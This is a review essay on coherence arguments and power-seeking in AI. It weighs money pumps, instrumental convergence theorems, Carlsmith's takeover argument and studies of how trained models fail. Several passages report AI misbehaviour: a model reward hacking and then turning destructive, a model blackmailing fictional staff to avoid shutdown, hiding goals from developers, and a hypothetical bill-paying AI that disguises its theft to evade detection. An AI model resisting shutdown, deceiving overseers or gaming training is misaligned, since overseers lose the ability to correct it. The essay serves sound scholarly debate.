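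Philosophers are still working out how much these arguments must assume. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends a weak version of independence from minimal assumptions, but the versions strong enough for expected utility theory need notably stronger ones. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, however, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) do without the usual assumption that rational agents expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. They construct a money pump for agents who care whether they know the odds, such as someone who would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of balls than on one with an unknown mix.

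### Replies to Thornley

Some replies to Thornley's post were about its wording. One commenter called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence, and doubted that many people had claimed every advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. His egg-and-album agent is a counterexample to that claim if it follows his policy and the policy's assumptions hold.

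Yudkowsky replied that he cared about domination, not about whether a utility function could represent the agent, and he asked for a concrete example. A follow-up suggested that Thornley's reasoning would also apply to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His agent does want things, and he saw no reason why it couldn't be very powerful. Another critic asked for a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem "very dumb". A reasonable candidate, though only a proposal, is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant, which works hard at either taxes or email but has no preference about which comes next.

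A more damaging reply is that, after enough choices, an observer might be unable to distinguish an agent following Thornley's policy from one with complete preferences. Each time the agent turns something down, the policy restricts what it can choose next. If it chooses the album over the egg, for example, it must later refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agrees that the agent would become indistinguishable after a wide enough variety of decisions, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

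He made other concessions. If an agent gives up X for a gamble and the gamble turns out badly, his original policy could stop it from accepting a slightly worse version of X, even though that would be better than what it now has. He therefore restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since giving up X. He also became less sure that we should assume an advanced AI knows which trades are coming. Without that assumption, he thinks there may be a case for expecting transitive preferences.

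Incomplete preferences require only a small change to expected utility theory, as several commenters observed. We can describe the agent with two utility functions and say that it prefers one option to another only when both functions give the first option a higher expected utility.

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A, the egg | 10 | 4 |
| A−, the egg minus a dollar | 9 | 3 |
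| B, the album | 5 | 8 |

Both functions rank A above A−, but they disagree about how either compares with B. If the agent picked one function at random and followed it throughout, it would end up with the egg or the album and never with A−. So Thornley's agent is quite close to a maximiser in form. It can still behave very differently, because its designers can give it as many gaps as they can manage, including about matters they would like it to leave alone.

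### How much pressure a money pump applies

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the argument into three claims and rejects each of them. The claims are that there is a money pump for every axiom, that nobody can money-pump advanced AI, and that the conclusion helps us predict what such AI will do.

The first claim fails because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would never accept any risk of some terrible outcome C. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.01% risk of C. That may seem excessive, but each penny removes a risk of C, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

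He is more interested in whether an AI would bother to protect itself. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences like the town's over the playground, the fire station and the tax cut. Perhaps nobody exploits these cycles, or perhaps voting has advantages that make up for them. An AI likewise loses nothing from a money pump that nobody operates. Someone who wanted to take advantage of the AI could lie to it or threaten it instead, and even perfectly consistent preferences would not protect it from either.

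Protection also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any system could perform, and effort used to remove inconsistencies could instead go towards, say, understanding the stock market better. An AI that designs its own successor might also object to a more consistent one. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a transitive successor must lack at least one of those preferences, so the successor may use resources to make a change that the AI would consider a change for the worse.

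Bales concludes that competition and training will probably push advanced AI towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in the situations it meets most often and where people could actually exploit it. This is much weaker than claiming that AI will become an expected-utility maximiser, but a defender of the catastrophe argument could accept it, since a system that only approximately maximises something could still be dangerous. The danger depends much more on what the system maximises than on whether it does so exactly.

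### The robot that twitches

Bales's third objection, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made in 2018, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that, for every possible history of the world so far, assigns 1 to whatever the robot would do next and 0 to anything else. Since this robot is harmless, learning only that a system maximises expected utility gives us no reason to fear it.

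By the same method, we can describe the agent that went from A to B to C and back to A as rational. Perhaps it wanted B at the first moment, C at the second and A at the third, and was willing to pay for each trade. Many people pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, and no one is exploiting them. Thornley uses a similar case, about ice cream, to argue that outward behaviour isn't all that matters. Someone who keeps paying to change flavour is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about the sequence of trades. We can't predict whether she will stop until we know which she cares about.

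Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks people conclude too much from it, because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. She imagines two couples, each in a parked car. One couple is content to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a reason to change what it is doing.

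An AI can be in the position of the second couple. Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership she can't use in the mornings. We could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence, but if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and keep her money, it is failing by its own standards. Both the assistant and its makers then have a reason to change how it makes choices.

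Grace expects changes of this kind to make agents more effective at pursuing goals. If an agent is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about dolphins. It will then waste less, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans. She thinks this pushes AI at least weakly towards danger, but she doesn't know how strongly, and she notes that humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years.

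Her reply works against the twitching robot, but that is an artificial case that few developers would produce by accident. The reply is weaker against the agents that critics such as Grietzer have in mind. If reform leaves an agent "similar to their starting point but less conflicted", as Grace puts it, then an agent that cares about acting kindly should become more consistently kind, and would have no reason to start caring about results alone. Coherence is therefore bad news in a system that cares about acquiring things, but fairly good news in one that cares about behaving well, because it makes a system better at whatever it already cares about.

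### Coherent agents that don't want the world

Several critics have described useful agents that are coherent but don't try to take over the world. One example is a program that trades shares by copying an imaginary trader who cares only about profit. The program scores 1 for copying the trader's choice if that choice is legal, 1 for making no trade if it is illegal, and 0 for anything else. If the trader could earn $500 from a legal trade or $50,000 from insider dealing, and chooses the insider dealing, the program makes no trade.

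The program maximises a utility function, and no sequence of offers can turn it into a money pump, because its scores never rank options in a cycle. It gives up $50,000, but that is a loss only to someone who cares about profit and not the law. It also gives up the legal $500, because the imaginary trader would not have chosen that trade. A designer could fix this by giving the most profitable legal trade the highest score instead.

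The program has an action-based preference, like Grietzer's agent, but its behaviour depends on how the score is defined. As described, it scores only its immediate act. If its designers instead told it to collect as many points as possible over its lifetime, it might make one illegal trade today to avoid being switched off before it could make a thousand legal ones.

A chess engine has no preferences about anything beyond the board. We could call its preferences radically incomplete, but nobody can exploit the gaps, because the engine only chooses moves.

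A defender can fairly object that a chess engine can't run a company, and that a trading program that gives up $50,000 may lose business to one that doesn't. Defenders may also say that they never cared much about the exact theorem, and that agents with goals about the wider world will be easier to train, more successful, or more likely to emerge once AI does most AI research. These are serious claims about engineering and competition, and money-pump thought experiments can't establish them.

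Both sides can accept that a capable AI has some reason to resolve conflicts between its preferences when they actually leave it worse off, and that the result may look much like a maximiser. They can also accept that an AI with coherent preferences might care about the future of the world, its own conduct or a chessboard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the argument implies nothing about which things to value. A prediction of catastrophe therefore needs a separate reason to expect that the AI will have goals that more power would help it achieve.

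## Whether having a goal leads to seeking power without limit

People who expect most AI systems to seek power usually argue from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that a wide range of agents will seek things such as survival and resources because these help with almost any final goal.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with goals will tend to seek resources. Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his remark about space, time, matter and energy: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes diamonds have different goals, but both need matter and energy. In 2012 Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent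 agents are likely to pursue them.

### From useful to catastrophic

That last inference is a large step. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
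- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Anyone who argues that AI could lead to catastrophe has to explain why AI systems would differ from people in this respect.

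Goal Realization alone would not make an agent pursue power, even one with no scruples. Arbital's entry gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco on a $20,000 plane ticket, but could also buy one from someone else for $400. Seizing power likewise has to be better than the other available plans, not just better than doing nothing. The entry also treats convergence as a default that designers might deliberately avoid, but does not estimate how likely they are to succeed.

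### Three outcomes against one

Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorem. A small example shows how it works.

Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Whichever outcome it reaches is permanent. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an AI that maximises reward stays on in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases.

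The theorem extends this to agents that move through a series of states. Roughly, if one action leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, it is optimal under at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. V*(s) is the highest total reward it can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If all 24 orders are equally likely, staying on has a power of 9 and shutting down has a power of 4.75.

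Here, "most reward functions favour staying on" means that if we take any reward function and reshuffle its rewards among the outcomes, at least as many of the resulting functions favour staying on as favour shutting down. The claim is not based on a count of the goals that AI systems have or that training tends to produce.

Thorstad shows that such a count can mislead. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values favour some crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), credits a similar point to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't work.

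So the three-in-four figure is not the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. Bales and colleagues observe that instrumental convergence could be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the goals AI systems actually end up with. Turner's later argument about the robot and the rubbish is another reason for caution, since a system trained by a reward function need not adopt that function as its goal.

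The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an AI can move between but never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still offers three outcomes, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most AI systems would choose Dreamland over staying on.

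A defender could reply that a clever AI would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad is sympathetic, but points out that this reply gives up the way of counting outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive. We have to know something about what the AI values to decide which outcomes to count separately, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

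The theorem also falls well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown mainly explains why an AI already trying to take control would be hard to stop, not why it would try. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that a superintelligent agent may tend to preserve its options but argues that disempowering people could remove some of them, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if an AI saw disempowering humanity as the only way to avoid shutdown.

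### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that agents that aren't maximisers can also tend to seek power. They call a decision-maker *retargetable* if changing some setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to a range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to random ones, and to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

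We can check this with the four outcomes, by trying different rules on all 24 orders of the rewards.

| Rule for choosing an outcome | Average chance of staying on |
|---|---|
| Take the best | 75% |
| Take the worst | 75% |
| Toss a coin between the best two | 75% |
| Draw one at random, ignoring the rewards | 75% |
| Shut down if that is among the best two; otherwise take the best | 50% |
| Always shut down | 0% |

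The result therefore depends very little on maximising. An agent that always takes the worst outcome avoids shutdown as often as one that takes the best. But this also makes the result less alarming. An agent that chooses by drawing lots usually stays on because three of the four possible draws leave it on, and that isn't seeking power in any ordinary sense.

The last two rules weaken the tendency by giving shutdown special treatment. Developers can try to give it special treatment too, and they don't choose training data and rewards by shuffling them. The theorem on retargetable systems is a useful warning that a training method flexible enough to produce many kinds of behaviour could easily produce an AI that resists shutdown. How often that happens depends on the method and the people using it.

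### Taking what lies in reach

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, and an AI's total score is the sum of its scores for each region. Resources let the AI do more, and it can move them between regions. It always carries out the plan with the highest total score.

Suppose people live in a region whose condition doesn't affect the AI's score. If the AI can collect resources there without any lasting loss, and those resources would improve its best result elsewhere, every optimal plan includes collecting some. The same holds if the AI cares about the region a little. Suppose its best score elsewhere is 20 without the region's resources and 25 with them. The AI will take resources from the region if the difference between the region's best and worst conditions is worth only 3 points to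 it, but the theorem doesn't determine what it will do if the difference is worth 8.

An AI could satisfy the theorem by taking very few resources, for example by putting a single solar panel in an empty desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more drastic example, in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The AI scores a point for each 1 in the regions it values. It can burn a digit in any region to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. As long as enough 0s remain elsewhere, it burns all the digits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one. If it values the region, it burns the digits or sets them to 1, leaving at most a single 0. Either way, people who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s there would lose it.

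Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources elsewhere wouldn't be enough to make a powerful AI leave people alone. The AI would also have to decide that stripping the Earth wasn't worth the effort, even though each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their model predicts that AI systems would trade with people, as others have suggested, but only while trade yields more than force.

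Of the results discussed here, this one depends most on treating the AI as a maximiser. By definition, the AI takes the plan with the highest score, and in the example with 0s and 1s another 1 always raises the score. If the score stopped rising after a thousand 1s, the AI would then have no reason to burn anything more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that literally maximising expected utility would require something close to omniscience, although they expect a powerful approximation to behave similarly if it can work out how. They also say that people could avoid the danger by building no powerful maximisers or by giving them goals that include what people value.

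### Several goals and one score

In Thorstad's bank example, he has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for money. That is consistent with this model, because an agent can have several goals and still be a maximiser. If the money is worth 10 points to him and the harm to others is worth −50, his highest-scoring plan is to leave the bank alone. The bank is safe because of the weight he gives to other people, and it would not have that protection from an AI with the wrong weights.

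Thorstad describes two ways the weights could be dangerously wrong. An AI might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the loss. In his example of a harmless mistake, an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. Whether the mistake is harmless depends on how the value adds up. If an AI gives 1,000 points to people remaining in control and 1 point to each warehouse of green tea, it would not seize power to gain 500 extra warehouses, but it would to gain 2,000. But if all the tea in the universe could never be worth more than 500 points, the AI would not seize power for any amount of tea, even though it still maximises its total score.

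Whether training will produce dangerous weights is a separate question. According to Thorstad's account, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales give reasons to worry in their chapter on deceit and power. Goals learned in training may produce unwanted behavior in new situations, as with the system that kept picking up shields, and an AI with undesirable goals would have a reason to hide them from its developers. Thorstad describes a similar case, in which an AI was trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it hoarded them and ignored the chests. If training goes wrong in systematic ways like this, there are grounds for concern even if an AI's goals aren't random.

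Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that a language model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make the same kind of mistake. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands the request as people would, but only weak evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the means. But an AI that hoards keys is very different from one that values anything enough to disempower humanity for it, and Thorstad is right that getting from the first to the second needs a separate argument.

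### When more power is always better

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He agrees that the existing theorems rely on special assumptions about rewards and environments, and offers a more general theorem. He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes, then asks what an expected-utility maximiser would do if we knew nothing about its goals.

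If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extras, this agent is more likely to choose it. If the extras widen its choice in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose them. Tarsney suggests that survival is usually an improvement of this kind, because a surviving agent can do nothing and so bring about roughly what would have happened without it.

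Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no way to say which of two positions gives an agent more power. For example, suppose four outcomes are possible. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

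| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

We can't predict which position an unknown agent will choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would let us predict the choice without that knowledge.

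The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would give both agents in the table an expected utility of 1, the maximum. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But if future AI systems live among many other powerful agents, where a bid for power is risky and means giving up other things they value, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what they will do.

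An agent can have power, in his sense, without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, so an argument for catastrophe also has to show that an AI's aims would clash with ours.

Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power, as Grietzer's would. Such agents might turn down even an improvement in every direction. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, so agents in general could still tend to seek power. That reasoning is sound when we know nothing about the agent, but it applies less well to an AI whose developers have trained it to dislike seizing power, unless the training fails.

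Tarsney gives the three-part argument better support, but mainly for Goal Realization and, when absolute power is within reach, Goal Pursuit. He acknowledges that he has not argued that real AI systems' goals will resemble random ones. He adds that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

### How easy a takeover has to be

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes the six-premise argument that Thorstad criticises. Carlsmith has since accepted part of the criticism. In 2025 he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now argues that serving some part of an AI's motivation isn't enough to make the AI seek power, because the AI's satisfaction with a peaceful plan, its inhibitions and its aversion to failure may outweigh that part.

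His 2024 post gives the example of someone who wants to spend the next week with her family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let her check repeatedly that the paperclip existed, but it would mean a month away from home hacking computers and building infrastructure. The sensible choice is to stay with her family and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. A person might also gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift but have no interest in the wasteland left after conquering it with nuclear weapons. And an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

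Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument relies heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. Neither the risk of failure nor a dislike of particular methods would do much to deter such an AI, so even a slight preference for power may be enough for it to try. Without that premise, we have to look in detail at what the AI wants and what it risks.

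One commenter on the post thinks that takeover could be a poor choice for an AI even when it is easy. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services, get rich legally and buy an enormous number of them. A war would be wasteful, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist. The commenter adds that people with different values live side by side without constantly trying to overthrow one another. Another participant replies that a takeover might not involve war, because AI systems could invent an ideology so persuasive that people would willingly starve to feed the robot economy.

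Arbital's entry applies the plane ticket test to this proposal and concludes that an unopposed superintelligence maximising paperclips would expand without restraint if that yielded 10⁵⁵ paperclips and respecting property yielded far fewer. This is correct for an unopposed AI whose score rises with every paperclip, but it is a poor guide to an AI that faces serious opposition or wants only as many paperclips as it can buy.

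Carlsmith also assumes that an AI weighs its plans roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would, but his argument works with a weaker assumption. An AI that never searched for the highest possible score might still accept a takeover plan if it came across one that was plainly better than its peaceful plan and had no downside. A satisficer whose peaceful plan was good enough would have no need to look for one. People can also make a takeover harder by securing their computers and having other AI systems check the AI's work.

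## What trained AI systems do

Whether an AI would accept a promising takeover plan depends on its goals, which developers can't write into it directly. Training doesn't put the objective function into the model, so no one can find out what an AI would pursue just by reading its training code.

### The gap between the objective and the model

Maier and colleagues deny that training does this, and they divide the shortfall into three parts. Let L be a model's loss, a score where lower is better, over all the situations it could meet in use. Then

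L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose the best possible model would have a loss of 0.02, but no network of the chosen size can get below 0.05, so the approximation error is 0.03. The network that best fits the finite training sample has a loss of 0.09 on new data, so the estimation error is 0.04. Training stops short of that network, at a loss of 0.10, which adds an optimisation error of 0.01. The model fully meets its objective only if all three errors are zero.

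Estimation error matters most here because it changes what the model learns to aim at. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs, comes to associate them with foliage, and then misses insects on other backgrounds. More data can remove this shortcut, but no finite dataset removes them all. A widely used system may also change the situations it encounters, as when a recommendation system's suggestions alter people's habits.

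This is a strong argument against reading a model's goals off its training objective, but it does little to show how large the gap is. A classifier that makes one mistake in a million also fails to meet its objective fully. Maier and colleagues use Goodhart's law to connect the gap to loss of control. They argue that because nobody can describe the gap mathematically, nobody can distinguish it from the kind that makes results steadily worse under harder optimisation, or tell in advance where the decline would begin. That is a good reason for caution, and they use it to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. It is a weaker basis for predicting loss of control, because being unable to rule out a dangerous gap does not show that one exists.

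An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a training objective can leave much of what a model learns undetermined. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes training its model Claude in environments where cheating was possible. When researchers told Claude not to cheat, it cheated anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways. In Amodei's account, it had decided that it must be a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Cheating presumably earned a high score under both instructions, but what the model learned from that score depended on whether cheating counted as disobedience.

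### A fixed goal in charge of everything else

The classic scenarios require more than a goal that differs from the training objective. The blogger nostalgebraist lists their usual assumptions in the LessWrong post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. The AI has one final goal, which nothing inside the AI can change. The outermost loop of the AI's thinking, which nostalgebraist calls a "wrapper", serves this goal and decides which abilities to use and when.

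The abilities inside the wrapper serve smaller goals of their own. An AI that wants paperclips would still win at chess by looking for good chess moves, because wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose them. So the AI's abilities don't come from the wrapper. Humans became far more capable than other apes without one, and their goals often change, sometimes with their approval. Nostalgebraist asks why training would produce a wrapper at all. An AI that already has a fixed final goal would protect it from interference, but that doesn't explain why training would give it one.

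Nostalgebraist thinks an AI with a wrapper is inevitably hard to align, while an AI without one might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as people are. Humans might still lose their position as the dominant species, which nostalgebraist thinks would be pretty bad but not an "inevitable world-ending nightmare".

Defenders of the classic picture reply that changeable goals tend to become stable once an agent can alter itself. Suppose a woman turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and her two selves want different things. Each self has a reason to chain up the other, or the two might agree on a lasting compromise. Either way, one stable set of aims replaces two. Defenders add that an AI whose goals kept changing would still find resources useful for most of them.

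The werewolf is a good example of goals that undo each other's work. But someone who gives up chess for gardening has no such conflict, and her earlier self had no strong reason to prevent the change. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post expects the pull towards a fixed goal to be tiny compared with the pull towards whatever people train an AI to do. The commenter's evidence is that training data have mattered enormously to what every AI system so far has learned, including systems that learn by playing against themselves. That record is a reasonable guide to systems that people train, but it would be less reliable for an AI that was rewriting itself.

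### Paperclips and staples

Amodei similarly objects to the idea that training must produce a power-seeker, though he also rejects the idea that AI can't go wrong because developers train it to obey. As he presents it, the usual argument that training produces power-seekers is that a model trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with all of them and will apply that lesson to the real world. He thinks this argument assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and that they pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way.

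Anthropic's researchers have found that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which Amodei calls "personas", during pre-training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. They also found that post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone.

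Critics call this a straw man. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to want a vast number of strange things, and Yudkowsky says he uses a single goal only because it is easier to explain. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would affect the world in much the same way as one that wanted only paperclips.

A calculation shows why. Suppose an AI divides its resources between p paperclips and s staples, and gives each plan a score of

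√p + ln(1 + s).

Both terms rise more and more slowly, but the logarithm slows down sooner. The best division depends on how much the AI has.

| Total resources | Paperclips | Staples | Share for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 998,003 | 1,997 | 99.8% |

The AI looks balanced when it has few resources, but almost like a paperclip maximiser when it has many. Adding a hundred more terms to its objective wouldn't help if one term levelled off much more slowly than the rest. So Amodei's critics are right that having many goals is no protection by itself.

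But the calculation assumes that the AI adds up everything it values and chooses the plan with the highest total. Amodei also denies that models work like this, and the straw man charge doesn't address that part of his objection. If a model acts like a patient teacher in one conversation and a ruthless trader in another, it may have no single total that extra resources would increase. The critics expect this variety to disappear as models overcome their limitations, and Amodei's evidence about current models can't rule that out.

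He still thinks AI could be dangerous, and none of the behaviour described here requires an AI that maximises anything. Models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be focused and persistent, and some destructive. He expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. A model might absorb stories about machines that rebel, or decide that it is inside a video game that it can win only by exterminating humanity. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

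### Steady errors and scattered ones

If an AI pursues the wrong goal competently, it should go wrong in the same way again and again. If it is merely confused, its mistakes should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how models fail, in research for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

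Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, like that of a clock that is always ten minutes fast, and variance, like that of a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The researchers measured this by asking each question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. For the two multiple-choice tests, they used ten sets of worked examples and made three attempts with each. The leading models they tested, as of summer 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They studied the effect of size with the Qwen3 family, whose largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

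| Test | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Departing from the correct answer |
| SWE-bench | Repairs real software, using tools | Failing the software's own checks |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about matters such as its own survival | Departing from the answer that developers consider safe |
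| Artificial optimiser | Imitates a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface | Ending away from the lowest point |

Their most robust finding is that the variance share rose with the length of reasoning in every setting. They sorted questions by how much text a model produced while working on them, except on SWE-bench, where they counted actions. In an open-ended version of the safety questions, which had no correct answer to measure bias against, longer reasoning went with more varied answers.

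Because harder questions may prompt longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had a clearly higher variance share than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chance to notice and correct mistakes.

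Larger Qwen3 models did better on questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, the share of the remaining error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

The artificial optimiser gave a clearer result. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to copy the step-by-step program. As network size increased, the networks finished nearer the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. This is evidence against the idea that a network first becomes a competent optimiser and later acquires the right objective. But the networks were tiny, and their training examples all came from a program with the correct target.

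Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. An AI that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't consider such failures safe. They also warn that their tests had well-defined targets. If developers choose a training target badly, a more capable model may fail more consistently to do what they wanted, and this bias could come to dominate the error. They therefore favour giving relatively more attention to reward hacking and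 mistaken training objectives.

### What the variance share can hide

The variance share is easy to mistake for a measure of how aimless a model is. Take a question with two answers, and suppose the model gives the right one with probability p. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the model's average answer is p. With squared error,

error = 1 − p,

bias² = (1 − p)²,

variance = p(1 − p).

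Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. On a question like this, the variance share is just the model's accuracy.

| Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Suppose an AI that pays a company's bills has the goal of stealing from it. It diverts one payment in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid leaving a pattern. Because it handles the other 99% correctly, 99% of its error is variance. It therefore looks almost perfectly "incoherent", even though it has a single purpose and a sensible plan for achieving it.

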